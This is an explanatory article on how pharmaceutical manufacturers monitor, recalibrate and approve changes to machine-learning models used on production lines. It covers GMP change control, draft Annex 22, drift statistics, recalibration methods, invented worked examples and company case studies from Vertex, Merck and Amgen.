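# Human oversight of model recalibration in pharmaceutical and life-sciences manufacturing

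## Models on drug production lines and what it means to recalibrate them

Recalibration in drug manufacturing means changing the parameters of a deployed machine learning model (the numbers it acquired in training) so that its outputs match reality again. Drug makers use such models to estimate product quality during production, detect defective units and advise on machine settings. A model is trained on data the plant has already collected, and it can become inaccurate as raw materials, equipment and sensors change. By then the plant is usually making medicines for sale, so correcting the model changes a regulated process, and someone has to decide whether to allow it.

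### What good manufacturing practice demands

Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is a set of legally backed rules for making medicines consistently and to the required quality. Manufacturers need these rules because many laboratory tests destroy the tablet or vial. They can therefore test only a small sample from each batch and have to infer the quality of the rest from how they made it.

The manufacturer therefore first proves the process, typically by making three batches at commercial scale and showing that all meet their specification. It then fixes the materials, equipment and settings in approved documents. After that, it may alter the process only through change control, the documented procedure by which staff assess, approve and carry out a proposed change and check the result. According to *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments*, GMP rests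 on control, reproducibility and traceability, and machine-learning models fit badly with those principles when they go on learning or when the basis for their decisions is hard to see.

Machine learning also complicates initial validation. Participants at an October 2023 meeting of companies, academics and regulators acknowledged that three batches made under ideal conditions may not show how a model handles the ordinary variation of a working plant (European Medicines Agency, *2nd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting*, 2024). They agreed that a single demonstration could not establish that a model was fit for its purpose, and they favoured a plan for continuous validation and maintenance, of which recalibration is a part.

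Several people share responsibility for a model. The process expert, called a "subject matter expert" in regulators' documents, knows the manufacturing step in depth. The data scientist builds the model and later retrains it. The quality unit, which is independent of production, has authority to approve or reject procedures, changes and batches. In the European Union, a Qualified Person, whose duties are set by the EU's medicines directive, must also certify each batch before it goes on sale. Regulators at the 2023 meeting stressed that a human Qualified Person must make this decision, with technology only in support, even where models make some production or quality control decisions. The United States has no Qualified Person role, and the quality unit releases the batch.

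The most detailed account of who does what for a model is PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, which would add a chapter on artificial intelligence to the EU's GMP guide. PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, is an association of medicines inspectorates, and it consulted on the text with the European Commission from July to October 2025. Under the draft, a process expert is responsible for the description of the model's intended use and for the acceptance criteria, which set the performance the model must reach in testing. Process experts, quality staff, data scientists and IT staff must work together from the choice of algorithm to daily operation. Any change to the model, the system around it or the process it serves must go through change control. The draft drew about 1,300 comments, and the authorities had not issued a final version by 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online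 published *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency expected to finish by the end of that year.

Older duties apply in the meantime. *How Extensive is GMP and GDP Training in the Pharmaceutical Industry* notes that both the EU guide and the US regulations allow only trained staff to work in production and quality control, and that staff need further training whenever their working environment changes. Adding a model to the line is such a change. The quality unit must also review what software produces. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter over AI-generated documents and recommendations that authorised quality staff had not adequately reviewed before use, according to the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE).

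### What the models do

A soft sensor is a model that uses easy measurements to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure directly. For example, a laboratory assay of drug content takes hours, while a sensor beside the line takes a reading in seconds. The Research Center Pharmaceutical Engineering (RCPE), an Austrian institute, built several such tools for the ConsiGma-25, an industrial line that turns powder into tablets in one continuous flow. According to a European Medicines Agency meeting report, RCPE monitored the drug concentration and the size of wet granules as they passed, and estimated from process data how quickly the finished tablets would dissolve. It also estimated the moisture left after drying, using the physics of heat and mass rather than machine learning. RCPE aimed to discard bad material early. When it deliberately disturbed the line, the line coped better and wasted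 less than in standard operation, though the report contains no figures for either.

Makers of biological drugs face a similar problem with living cells, because no probe directly measures how fast the cells grow and feed. DataHow, a software company, combines equations for the conservation of material with a machine learning component that estimates those rates. DataHow regards the machine learning component as the weakest part, so it calculates how far new process conditions are from those in the training data. People should trust a prediction less as that distance grows.

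In some jurisdictions, manufacturers must inspect every filled container of an injectable medicine. Conventional software for automated visual inspection wrongly rejects many good containers. Deep learning can reduce these false rejections, according to IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a 2026 paper from the trade body for research-based drug companies. Roche's system is a robot for small and medium batches. Its arms turn each container in front of six camera stations, and neural networks, trained by the equipment vendor's experts, search the images for defects. Roche planned to check the system with test kits, sets of containers that its own experts had examined repeatedly. In October 2023, the robot was still one to two years from use in Roche's plants.

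Some models recommend machine settings or other actions. On the ConsiGma-25, RCPE ran algorithms that looked for faults and sent the operator suggestions about what to do. This arrangement is called human-in-the-loop because a person must accept or reject the model's output before it takes effect. (The term also applies when a person must accept or reject a new version of a model.) The same line had a controller that automatically adjusted process settings to keep granules at their target size. An error in the controller's model therefore reaches the product without the operator having to act on it, unlike an error in the suggestions.

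### How common they are

The industry has many AI pilots but narrower routine use. ISPE surveys the industry almost every year and usually receives around 400 responses. *Pharma 4.0* (Canzoneri, Heesakkers and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the edition that ran from late 2024 to early 2025, artificial intelligence and machine learning had the most pilot projects of the 19 technologies listed, but relatively few implementations at small or large scale. At an ISPE conference in December 2025, regulators described AI as already in routine use for visual inspection, among other tasks, but they had not yet inspected any high-risk AI used in batch-release decisions. This account comes from Redmond's *Pharma 4.0™ and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an informal summary that the agencies did not vet.

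Other figures need careful reading. SupplyChain360's *AI, Silos, and the Race to Compliance* reports that 17% of 161 technology leaders at large European drug manufacturers surveyed in 2025 used digital twins (computer models of a process or plant) at scale. Hexagon, a technology vendor, was one of the two firms behind that survey. Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain* gives a higher figure from mid-2026, when 34% of 157 professionals said their organisations had deployed AI in specific functions. But that figure covers the whole business, not only production, and respondents most often named drug discovery as the area where AI is most valuable.

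Regulators see the field differently because companies come to them with plans. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists the uses companies have raised: visual inspection, process models, prediction of maintenance needs and shelf life, and automatic counting of the tiny beads on which some cells grow. Neither this list nor any of the surveys counts the models running in commercial production. The safest reading is that many companies have tried such models, that inspection is the furthest along, and that few companies have relied heavily on a model when deciding whether to release a batch.

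### Three meanings of "calibration"

Engineers, chemists and statisticians use the word "calibration" differently. Calibrating an instrument means comparing its readings with a known standard and correcting any discrepancy. A technician might place a certified reference tile in front of a spectrometer and check that the reading is right. This doesn't change the model that interprets the readings, which can give wrong answers even when the spectrometer passes every check, perhaps because a supplier has started delivering a coarser powder. Chemists also use "calibration" to mean the original fitting of a model to spectra.

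Statisticians call a model well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If an inspection model gives each of 100 vials an 80% probability of being defective, for example, about 80 of them should turn out to be defective. One measure of calibration is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the defect was there and 0 if it was not. A stated 90% adds 0.01 to the sum when the vial is defective and 0.81 when it is sound, so lower scores are better. ISPE's *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence* uses "calibration" in this sense, with the Brier score as its metric. Adjusting stated probabilities can be useful, but it is narrower than recalibration, which changes a deployed model's parameters, by a simple correction or by retraining on new data, to bring its outputs back into line with reality.

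Who starts that change depends on the kind of model. A static model's parameters stay fixed during use and change only when people release a new version. A dynamic model updates itself from new data during use. PIC/S makes the same distinction in draft Annex 22, which would exclude dynamic models from critical applications. IFPMA reports that most models now used in manufacturing are static, or "locked" in industry terms. At the 2023 meeting, AstraZeneca gave the example of a machine that photographs culture plates and counts the microbes growing on them, using a model that the company would lock after validation.

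The label "static" is slightly misleading, because a static model can go through many versions over the life of a product. People can recalibrate it whenever they have reason to, but it stays the same between versions, so the model on the line is the one that staff tested and approved.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, and so are all its figures. A plant mixes a drug with inactive powders before pressing the blend into tablets. The target is a drug content of 100% of the label claim, the amount printed on the package, and the blend must stay between 95% and 105%. A sensor shines near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red, onto the moving powder. The drug and the other ingredients absorb different wavelengths to different degrees, so the spectrum of the returning light carries information about how much drug is there. A static model turns the spectrum into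 an estimate:

estimated drug content = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is the absorption at one wavelength, and the b's are the parameters. Training fitted the b's so that the estimates agreed as closely as possible with reference measurements, the trusted laboratory results for the same powder. Recalibration changes some or all of the b's.

When the plant first validated the model, its typical error, measured as root mean square error, was 1 percentage point. To calculate this, staff took the difference between the estimate and the laboratory result for each test sample, squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the model will give an estimate above 95% about one time in six for a blend that actually contains 94% and should fail.

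Suppose the model starts to read 2 points too high. The same 94% blend will now read around 96% and pass about five times in six. A good blend at 104% will read around 106%, and the plant will usually throw it away. The operator's screen may look normal in both cases.

The plant responds to this in a cycle. Staff detect the fault, usually by comparing the model's estimates with laboratory results. The data scientist recalibrates the model, which yields a candidate version with new b's, and the team tests that candidate on samples that were not used to make it. The quality unit then approves or rejects it. If the unit approves it, the plant releases the new version to the line (which is separate from releasing a batch for sale) and compares its estimates with laboratory results until they diverge again.

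## How a manufacturer finds out that a model needs recalibrating

A model that has gone wrong still produces plausible numbers, so staff can find the fault only by comparison. They can compare each new spectrum with the training spectra, which is immediate but doesn't show the true drug content. They can also compare the model's estimates with laboratory results, which do show it, but only for a few samples and hours or days late. Vertex and Merck, which have published descriptions of their monitoring, use both methods.

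### Why a validated model goes wrong

A powder's near-infrared spectrum depends on its grain size, packing and moisture as well as its drug content, because all of these affect how much light comes back to the sensor. If a new supplier's filler has coarser grains, the model's estimate of drug content may change even though the actual content hasn't. *Process Control of Drug Product Continuous Manufacturing Operations* (Medendorp, Shapally and colleagues, 2020) describes this risk for a two-drug tablet made by Vertex Pharmaceuticals. Whenever Vertex qualified a second supplier or changed the process, its staff had to work out whether the change would affect the model.

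The equipment changes too. Lamps age, and a replacement lamp doesn't give exactly the same light. Powder can stick to the sensor's window, which is why FDA's *Development and Submission of Near Infrared Analytical Procedures* (2021) advises manufacturers to keep the window clean throughout data collection. Worn tablet punches also affect sensors that measure finished tablets, because they leave a different surface.

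Moving to another site or scale can change several of these things at once. In *Rapid monitoring of fermentations*, researchers used near-infrared models to monitor a bacterial culture and found larger errors in a 10-litre reactor than in a 500-millilitre one. They attributed this largely to a different probe in a different position.

Manufacturers try to prepare for all this by training the model on varied material. The FDA recommends samples from several vendors and lots, and a range of drug contents wider than the specification. For the two-drug tablet, Vertex used 8 lots of one drug and 11 of the other, four production lines, and three spectrometers, which it followed through several maintenance cycles. But Medendorp and colleagues admit that some of the added variation made the model worse at measuring the drug, so a manufacturer can't simply train on everything. Training also can't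 include material from suppliers the manufacturer hasn't used yet.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

Sometimes the spectra change but their relationship to drug content doesn't. Suppose a feeder fault produces blends at 112%, when the training samples went up to only 110%. The model has to extrapolate, but a given spectrum still corresponds to the same drug content as before. If x is the spectrum and y the true drug content, the distribution p(x) has changed while p(y | x), the probability of each drug content given the spectrum, has not.

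Drift is more dangerous when p(y | x) changes. If a spectrum that used to come from a 98% blend now comes from a 96% blend, the model's parameters are wrong even if the spectrum looks familiar.

*Model Maintenance* (Wise and Roginski, 2014), a talk from the modelling company Eigenvector Research, describes a simulation of near-infrared measurements of iso-octane, a component of petrol, in mixtures with three other liquids. The model's typical error was 0.22 on a scale that ran from roughly 5 to 30. The error rose only to 0.33 when samples went outside the training range, but to 2.66 when they contained xylene, which was absent from the training data.

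Draft Annex 22 covers both problems in separate clauses. Under clause 10.4 of PIC/S's text, companies should regularly check that input data are still within the "sample space", meaning all the common and rare variations that the process expert described before testing. They should also define metrics for drift in those data. Under clause 10.3, companies should regularly monitor the model's performance against its test metrics to detect changes in the system, such as a deteriorating light. For a model that estimates drug content, those metrics are measures of error, so in practice clause 10.3 requires laboratory results. Neither clause specifies a statistic, a limit or a frequency, so the manufacturer has to choose them and defend the choice to an inspector.

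### Checking the inputs

A spectrum may contain hundreds of absorption values, most of which rise and fall together. Principal component analysis summarises them as a few patterns, called components, that account for most of the variation in the training spectra. Each new spectrum then gets a score for each component, which measures how strongly that pattern is present. According to *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), this and related methods are central to fault detection in the industry. Models built from physical equations often raise more false alarms and miss more faults, because the equations don't match the plant exactly.

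Engineers calculate two statistics from the scores. Hotelling's T-squared measures how far the new spectrum lies from the centre of the training data, along the patterns that the training data contained:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

Here t₁ is the score on component 1, measured from the training average, λ₁ is the variance of that score in the training data, and k is the number of components. Each term is therefore a squared distance in standard deviations. The residual statistic, Q, measures what the components fail to explain:

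Q = e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²

Each e is the difference between the measured absorption at one wavelength and the absorption rebuilt from the k components. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) gives Q in matrix form as x(I − PPᵀ)xᵀ, where x is the centred spectrum written as a row, I is the identity matrix and the columns of P are the components. An unusually large amount of drug in a blend tends to raise T², while a contaminant with its own absorption pattern tends to raise Q.

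The limit for T² comes from a standard distribution. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) describes T² as a generalised version of Student's t, the statistic for comparing averages. If the data follow a bell curve in every direction, the limit is

T² limit = F × k(N² − 1) / (N(N − k))

where N is the number of training spectra and F is the chosen percentile of the F distribution with k and N − k degrees of freedom. Take the invented blend model from the worked example, and suppose that it has 2 components and 100 training spectra. At the 99th percentile F is 4.83, so the limit is about 9.85. A spectrum that lies 1 standard deviation from the average on one component and 3 on the other has a T² of 1² + 3² = 10, just over the limit.

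Even a sound model will exceed a 99% limit on about 1% of readings. If the invented sensor reads the powder every 30 seconds, day and night, that happens about 29 times a day. One remedy is to wait for several high readings in a row. In *OperAItor* (2026), a system for operating a simulated chemical process, the software confirms a fault only after three consecutive readings above the limit. On the invented line, three in a row would happen by chance about once a year if the readings were independent. Neighbouring readings of the same powder aren't independent, so it would happen more often. Waiting for the two extra readings delays the alarm by one minute.

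A deeper weakness of statistical limits is that they show how unusual a spectrum is, not how wrong the estimate is. *Tabular foundation models for robust calibration of near-infrared chemical sensing data* (2026) used T² only to pick out unusual samples, then measured the models' errors on those samples separately. Wise and Roginski suggest setting the limits from the error itself. For one instrument whose wavelength scale tended to slip, they shifted a set of stored spectra by up to one pixel in steps of a tenth of a pixel, ran the model on each version and recorded the error, T² and Q. An engineer can then decide how much error is acceptable and read off the corresponding limits for T² and Q.

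An alarm may also have a cause unrelated to the model. *A Feasibility Study towards the On-Line Quality Assessment of Pesto Sauce Production* reports a test of both statistics on near-infrared data from a food factory. Five groups of samples exceeded the T² limit, and all five were taken while the line was restarting.

The statistics can also fail to detect a real change. If a new filler absorbs slightly at the same wavelengths as the drug, for example, the spectrum looks like that of an ordinary blend with a little more drug in it, and both T² and Q stay low. Wise and Roginski consider it unlikely but possible that a change will escape both statistics, and they recommend laboratory checks as well.

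### Checking the outputs

Reference measurements are slow and hard to pair with the model's estimates. The sensor measures a small patch of moving powder, which is gone by the time a technician takes a sample. The FDA accepts that a spectrum and its reference result may come from different samples, but it expects the manufacturer to justify the pairing. The laboratory method also has errors, so a difference between the model's estimate and the laboratory result doesn't always mean the model is wrong.

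In the worked example, suppose that staff take ten samples a week and subtract each laboratory result from the model's estimate. (These figures are invented too.) One week the model reads 1.5 percentage points higher on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 1.0. Chance alone will make the average differ from zero by some amount, so the data scientist calculates

t = mean difference / (standard deviation / √n) = 1.5 / (1.0 / √10) ≈ 4.7

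With ten pairs, a model with no offset would give a t above 2.26 or below −2.26 only 5% of the time. The result is far outside that range, so the model is almost certainly reading high. The size of the offset is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.2 points, which includes the 2 points assumed earlier.

A constant offset is a realistic fault to test for. In *An agile and robust in-line NIR potency deviation detection method*, Alam and Liu report that fragile near-infrared blend models often show an offset in the average estimate, and that manufacturers have to update such models frequently. They therefore used the model for an easier task, detecting deviations in drug content instead of estimating the content itself.

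The average can also mask other faults. *In‐line Raman spectroscopy real‐time glucose prediction method* (Thomas, Marks and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Merck uses in commercial production of a pneumococcal vaccine. A laser probe in the fermenter collects scattered light, and the model uses this light to estimate how much glucose the bacteria have left. The software withholds an estimate if T² exceeds its 99% limit or if a measure closely related to Q shows that the spectrum lies too far from the model. Merck also considers replacing the probe risky enough to require parallel testing, in which staff compare the model's estimates with the laboratory analyser's results.

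The paper lists 21 pairs from three such batches. The typical error was 0.94 grams per litre, inside the limit of 1, and Merck judged the model fit for use. The average difference, calculated from the listed pairs, is almost zero, but in all three batches the model read 1.2 to 1.6 grams too high at the lowest glucose level, and in one batch it read low at every level above 7. A t-test on the average difference would not have detected these errors. They may not matter for the vaccine, because Merck moved all 26 sampled commercial batches run with the model on to the next step within 1 gram per litre of the target. But staff should plot the differences against the true value as well as averaging them.

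### What false and missed alarms cost

If the invented plant runs its t-test every week, a sound model will fail it two or three times a year. Each time, staff may have to hold material, order more laboratory work and perhaps go back to manual testing. Merck's figures suggest that manual testing can loosen control, since its batches moved on within 3 grams per litre of the target when it relied on manual samples, instead of within 1. If staff recalibrate a sound model, they build a chance difference into it. Dahlgren, Macias and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quality & Regulatory Solutions for PAT in Continuous Manufacturing* that a line which depends on its model may have to stop while regulators consider an update, unless the regulators have already accepted another way of controlling the process.

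The plant could reduce false alarms to about one every two years by raising the critical value to 3.25. But the test would then miss a true offset of 1 point about half the time, compared with one time in five at the old value. Even at the old value, it would miss an offset of half a point in about seven weeks out of ten. Testing more samples would reduce both false alarms and missed offsets, but it would require more laboratory work.

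A missed alarm affects the product. With an offset of 1.5 points, a 94% blend will pass about seven times in ten. The harm also grows with the time between checks. If nothing else catches the fault, a weekly test leaves up to a week's production in doubt, and an annual test up to a year's.

### Vertex and the Trikafta models

*Process Analytical Technology (PAT) Model Lifecycle Management*, published in Spectroscopy, gives a fuller account of routine monitoring. Process analytical technology is the industry's term for measuring quality during production. Larry McDermott, a Vertex scientist, wrote the article in March 2023, and Vertex does not appear to have published a later account of these models.

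Vertex makes Trikafta, a tablet with three active drugs, on a continuous line. A near-infrared sensor examines the final powder blend, and nine models interpret the spectra. For each drug, one model relates the spectrum to drug content, and others classify the blend as typical (95% to 105% of target), too low or too high. Vertex wants no false negatives and accepts a few false positives.

Feeders that weigh the powder as they dispense it give an estimate of the blend's composition separate from the models', and the line removes material if that estimate falls outside 90% to 110%. The narrower near-infrared range serves as a warning. If the models drifted unnoticed, the feeder estimate would still reveal a large error in the blend, but not one of 6 or 7 percentage points.

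At Vertex, the software calculates two statistics for every spectrum, based on the same ideas as Q and T². One measures lack of fit and the other measures distance from the centre of the training data. If either exceeds its threshold, the software suppresses the result and alerts the operator. Staff also review trends for each batch. Once a year, they run a parallel test to compare the models with the laboratory and write a product review.

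Updates have no fixed timetable. Staff consider one when trends deteriorate, and they can plan one in advance when the company starts using a new supplier or site. A typical update can take up to two months, because the new version goes through the same steps as the original. Staff test it on samples that the laboratory has analysed, then on hundreds more with a wider range of drug content, and finally on tens of thousands of spectra from past production.

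Vertex developed the original models for this product in 2018 and started production in mid-2019 with three sets. By March 2023 it had updated two, while one original set was still in use and performing well. One update began when a model flagged blends during trial runs but the laboratory found them within specification. Staff concluded that the training samples had varied too little, so they added samples and adjusted the range of wavelengths. The new version was in place after five weeks. Another update followed a move to a contract manufacturer, whose equipment was not represented in the training data. For this product, Vertex only had to notify regulators after each update.

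These are the company's own figures, and they don't include how many alarms sounded or how many faults the checks missed. Still, they suggest a well-made model can last for years. *Implementation of a fully integrated CM direct compression and coating process* (Rosas, Brush and colleagues, 2023) also found that Merck's near-infrared models on a commercial tablet line were robust to operating conditions, though Merck still wrote procedures for upgrading them.

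Vertex replaced the near-infrared sensor for its two-drug tablet with weighing because the sensor's model took so much upkeep. The model needed parallel tests every year and after certain events, and each round of instrument maintenance meant new software settings and paperwork. "The model always needs maintenance," a Vertex executive said of an earlier product, in Healthcare Packaging's *From Batch to Continuous Manufacturing*. Before switching, Vertex compared the near-infrared results with a calculation from weights over ten batches and found the two within 2% of each other. Scales can't detect moisture, so Vertex had to show separately that moisture was under control.

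### What a person adds when an alarm sounds

It is easier to detect that something has gone wrong than to find out what, as Wise and Roginski point out. They offer a checklist of how each kind of fault usually appears:

| Fault | T² | Q | Agreement with laboratory | Reading of standard samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples outside the training range | High | Low to moderate | Good to fair | Good |
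| New variation, such as an unfamiliar ingredient | Fair to high | High | Fair to poor | Good |
| Changed relation between spectrum and drug content | Fair to moderate | High | Fair to poor | Good |
| Changed instrument | Moderate to high | High | Fair to poor | Poor |

The entries overlap so much that T² and Q alone rarely identify the cause. The last column is the most useful because a standard sample doesn't change, so if the instrument now reads it differently, the instrument is at fault. But someone has to fetch and measure the standard, and in cell culture there may not be one. According to *Innovative methodology for flexible monitoring of various bioprocesses*, it is practically impossible to establish standards when the instrument, cells, growth medium and feed all change together.

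People can also learn things the monitoring software has no data on. Wise and Roginski recommend asking what else changed, such as a raw material, a machine upstream or a setting, and whether the shift is steady or comes and goes. An operator can inspect the window or scan more tablets, as Vertex's operators did when the statistics for a tablet looked wrong.

This works only if people see enough data together. Pharmaceutical Online describes a model that classified the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. A company had trained it at a sterile plant and then used it at a packaging site, where it rated every incident medium or low. Quality staff approved each rating because each looked reasonable. They noticed the error only when they saw several months of ratings together in a periodic review.

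In the worked example, the process expert starts with the ten differences. The laboratory repeats two of the assays and gets the same results, the spectrometer reads its reference tile correctly, and the window is clean. T² has occasionally gone above 9.85, as it would with a sound model, but never for three readings in a row. The same is true of Q and its limit. However, the trend chart shows that Q's daily average rose nine days ago, the day the plant opened its first delivery from a second filler supplier. The expert now has a likely cause and a reason to request recalibration, but must still rule out a fault in the process.

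## How a model is recalibrated

A data scientist who recalibrates a model has to decide how much of it to change. The smallest correction alters one number and needs a handful of laboratory results, while the largest replaces every parameter and may need thousands of labelled examples. A larger change can repair faults that a smaller one can't, but it is easier to get wrong and harder for a reviewer to check.

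The calculations are much the same whether a person or the software starts them. Soft sensors that adjust themselves have a long history outside drug manufacturing. Kadlec, Grbić and Gabrys (2011) examined the algorithms these sensors use, drawing on machine learning theory, in *Review of adaptation mechanisms for data-driven soft sensors*.

### Correcting the offset and slope

The lightest method corrects the model's output. Staff compare recent estimates with reference measurements and fit a straight line:

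corrected estimate = a + s × estimate

An offset correction keeps s at 1 and changes only a. In the worked example, whose figures are all invented, the model reads 1.5 points too high, so a is −1.5. This is the same as subtracting 1.5 from b₀ in the model's formula and leaving the other b's unchanged. A reviewer can check the whole calculation by hand.

The samples used to calculate the correction limit its accuracy. The ten samples narrow the offset to somewhere between 0.8 and 2.2 points. If the offset is 2, the corrected model still reads half a point high and passes a 94% blend about three times in ten, compared with one time in six when the model was new. With only three samples, the uncertainty would be 2.5 points either way, which is more than the offset.

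Now suppose that the error grows with drug content. The model reads a 95% blend as 95.5, a 100% blend as 101.5 and a 105% blend as 107.5. The average error is still 1.5 points, but subtracting 1.5 corrects only the middle of the range:

| True drug content | Original estimate | After offset correction | After offset and slope correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95.5 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| 100 | 101.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
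| 105 | 107.5 | 106.0 | 105.0 |

With the offset correction alone, the plant would throw away good blends near both limits. The last column uses s = 0.833 and a = 15.4, which also corrects the readings near those limits. The opposite fault, in which the model understates differences in drug content by the same proportion, is more dangerous because a 94% blend would read 95.2 after an offset correction and pass nearly six times in ten.

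Routine samples seldom reveal a slope error, because a well-run plant makes blends close to 100%. The uncertainty in the slope (its standard error) is

scatter of the differences / (spread of drug content × √(n − 1))

If the ten routine samples have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the standard error of the estimated slope is 1.0 / (1.0 × √9), or 0.33, which is larger than the slope error of 0.2 in the example. With five blends prepared at 95% and five at 105%, the standard error falls to about 0.06. The plant therefore has to prepare special blends if it wants to correct the slope.

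Even then, a straight-line correction may not be enough. Rudnitskaya (2018), in *Calibration Update and Drift Correction for Electronic Noses and Tongues*, describes two comparisons in which slope and offset correction was the least effective method, both on sensors that measured metals dissolved in water. Those sensors work differently from a near-infrared probe, but the limitation is general. The correction uses only the model's final estimate, so two samples with the same estimate get the same correction, even if their estimates match for different reasons.

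When the instrument has changed, staff can correct the spectra without changing the model. They measure the same samples under the old and new conditions and calculate a formula that converts new spectra into the old form. Direct standardisation uses the whole spectrum to calculate each converted value, while a piecewise version uses only neighbouring wavelengths and so has fewer numbers to estimate. Rudnitskaya reports a test on gas sensors in which the piecewise version needed 5 samples and the direct version 11. Both need samples that stay the same between measurements.

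### Adding new samples and refitting

A refit changes the b's themselves. The data scientist adds the new spectra and their laboratory results to the original training set, then looks for the b's that minimise

(sum of squared errors on old samples) + w × (sum of squared errors on new samples)

The weight w matters because there are few new samples. The invented model has 100 training spectra. If a refit could change only b₀, ten new samples with w = 1 would move b₀ by 1.5 × 10/110, or 0.14 points, and most of the offset would remain. Setting w to 10 would give the old and new samples equal total influence and move b₀ by 0.75 points.

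A refit can do better than an offset correction because it can change every b. In the example, Q rose when the plant opened the second supplier's filler, so that filler probably leaves a pattern in the spectrum that was missing from the training data. The refit can reduce the influence of the wavelengths where the pattern is strong, and the model may then read blends made with either filler correctly. With an offset correction, the model would read 1.5 points too low if the plant went back to the first supplier.

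The number of new samples varies widely. Rudnitskaya lists updates to liquid sensors that used between four and seven. A refit on so few samples can be unreliable, because a model with hundreds of coefficients can fit ten new results almost perfectly by matching chance features of their spectra. Data scientists limit this risk by compressing each spectrum into a few components before fitting.

A refit can also help one measurement and harm another. In *Testing the Limits of a Portable NIR Spectrometer*, Casian, Gavan and colleagues (2021) first trained models on 31 powder mixtures of ibuprofen, paracetamol and caffeine at rest, with each drug at 80% to 120% of its target. Moving powder gives a different spectrum, so they measured the mixtures again in motion and refitted the models on both sets of measurements. In a trial blend, the refitted model was the best tested for paracetamol, and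 it corrected the original model's low readings for ibuprofen. For caffeine, only about 7% of the powder, the original model was still the best. This was a single blending run, but it is a good reason to check each drug separately.

After a refit, a reviewer can still read the list of added samples and see whether they cover the range. The reviewer can also plot the old and new b's against wavelength. A large change at a wavelength where neither the drug nor the new filler absorbs would need an explanation.

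### Giving recent samples more weight

Over the years, a training set accumulates samples from suppliers and equipment that the plant no longer uses. A moving window removes them by refitting the model on only the most recent samples, for example the latest 100. Whenever a new sample arrives, the software drops the oldest. At ten samples a week, this window would cover ten weeks on the hypothetical production line.

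Rare conditions can drop out of the window, and this risk grows as the plant runs better. If nearly every blend in those ten weeks was close to 100%, the model can fit the data with a small error by predicting about 100% whatever the spectrum. It would then look accurate in routine checks but miss a 94% blend.

Recursive updating reduces the influence of old samples gradually. A common form uses partial least squares, a method that compresses the spectrum into a few components chosen because they vary with the quantity of interest. Bakirov, Gabrys and Fay (2016), in *Multiple Adaptive Mechanisms for Data-driven Soft Sensors*, give the calculation. The software keeps a compact summary of the old model, makes the same kind of summary from the new batch, and stacks the two:

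X = [λS₀ᵀ ; S₁ᵀ] and Y = [λB₀Q₀ᵀ ; B₁Q₁ᵀ]

S relates the components to the inputs, Q relates the components to the output, and B links the two. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new batch. Fitting partial least squares to the stacked X and Y gives the updated model.

The forgetting factor λ ranges from 0, where old data have no influence, to 1, where they keep their full influence. Because the fit uses squared errors, a λ of 0.5 cuts the influence of old data to a quarter after one update and to 1/64 after three.

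Bakirov and colleagues tested this on records from three industrial processes, none of them pharmaceutical. One covered a year of a chemical reactor whose catalyst slowly lost its activity. With updates every 50 samples, the average error was 0.310 for a model that never changed, 0.138 for one that added new data without forgetting, and 0.023 for one with a λ of 0.5. On a much steadier drying process, updating without forgetting generally did at least as well as the stronger methods. So the right λ depends on how fast the process changes, which the data scientist may not know in advance.

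Forgetting old data quickly can make a model less accurate. In the third process, which measured exhaust gases, extreme values occurred about every five batches. A version of the software that forgot old data and added new sub-models often made larger errors just after these extremes. Bakirov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the extreme values. They also found that updating a model during a batch could make it drift, so they updated it only between batches.

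Each recursive update can change every model parameter and can run on very little new data. It doesn't need the old samples, which saves storage. But unless the plant keeps those samples and a copy of every model version, reviewers can't later reconstruct why the model gave a particular estimate.

Physical models have fewer parameters to adjust, and their values mean something. The European Medicines Agency's *3rd Listen and Learn Focus Group (LLFG) meeting report* (2024) describes a dryer at Hovione, a contract manufacturer. A near-infrared model and a physical drying model each estimate how much solvent is left in the powder. The software adjusts the physical model's parameters to fit the near-infrared data, then combines the two estimates with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to the more certain one:

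combined estimate = (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the estimates and v₁ and v₂ their variances. In an invented example, if the sensor gives 2.0% solvent with a standard deviation of 0.4 and the physical model gives 1.6% with a standard deviation of 0.2, the combined estimate is 1.68%. A reviewer can compare the adjusted parameters with published values, which Dahlgren and colleagues consider a strong reason to prefer physical models. But the near-infrared model is the reference here, so if it drifts, the adjustment will make the physical model drift too.

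### Amgen's models built on demand

Software can also select old samples by similarity instead of age. In just-in-time learning, the software builds a small model for each new spectrum from the most similar spectra in a library, then discards the model after one use. Researchers at the biotechnology company Amgen applied this to Raman spectroscopy, the laser technique that Merck uses to follow glucose in its vaccine fermenters. They wanted to avoid the laboratory trial runs that normally precede a new model, which take about two weeks each.

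Tulsyan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues, in *Spectroscopic model calibration in biomanufacturing using just-in-time learning*, set out the method in April 2019. The software measures the distance between the new spectrum x and each library spectrum z:

d = √((x₁ − z₁)² + (x₂ − z₂)² + … + (xₙ − zₙ)²)

The software picks the closest samples, always including the latest one measured in the current run. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each estimate a range of uncertainty. When the laboratory analyser later supplies a true value for a spectrum, the software adds the pair to the library.

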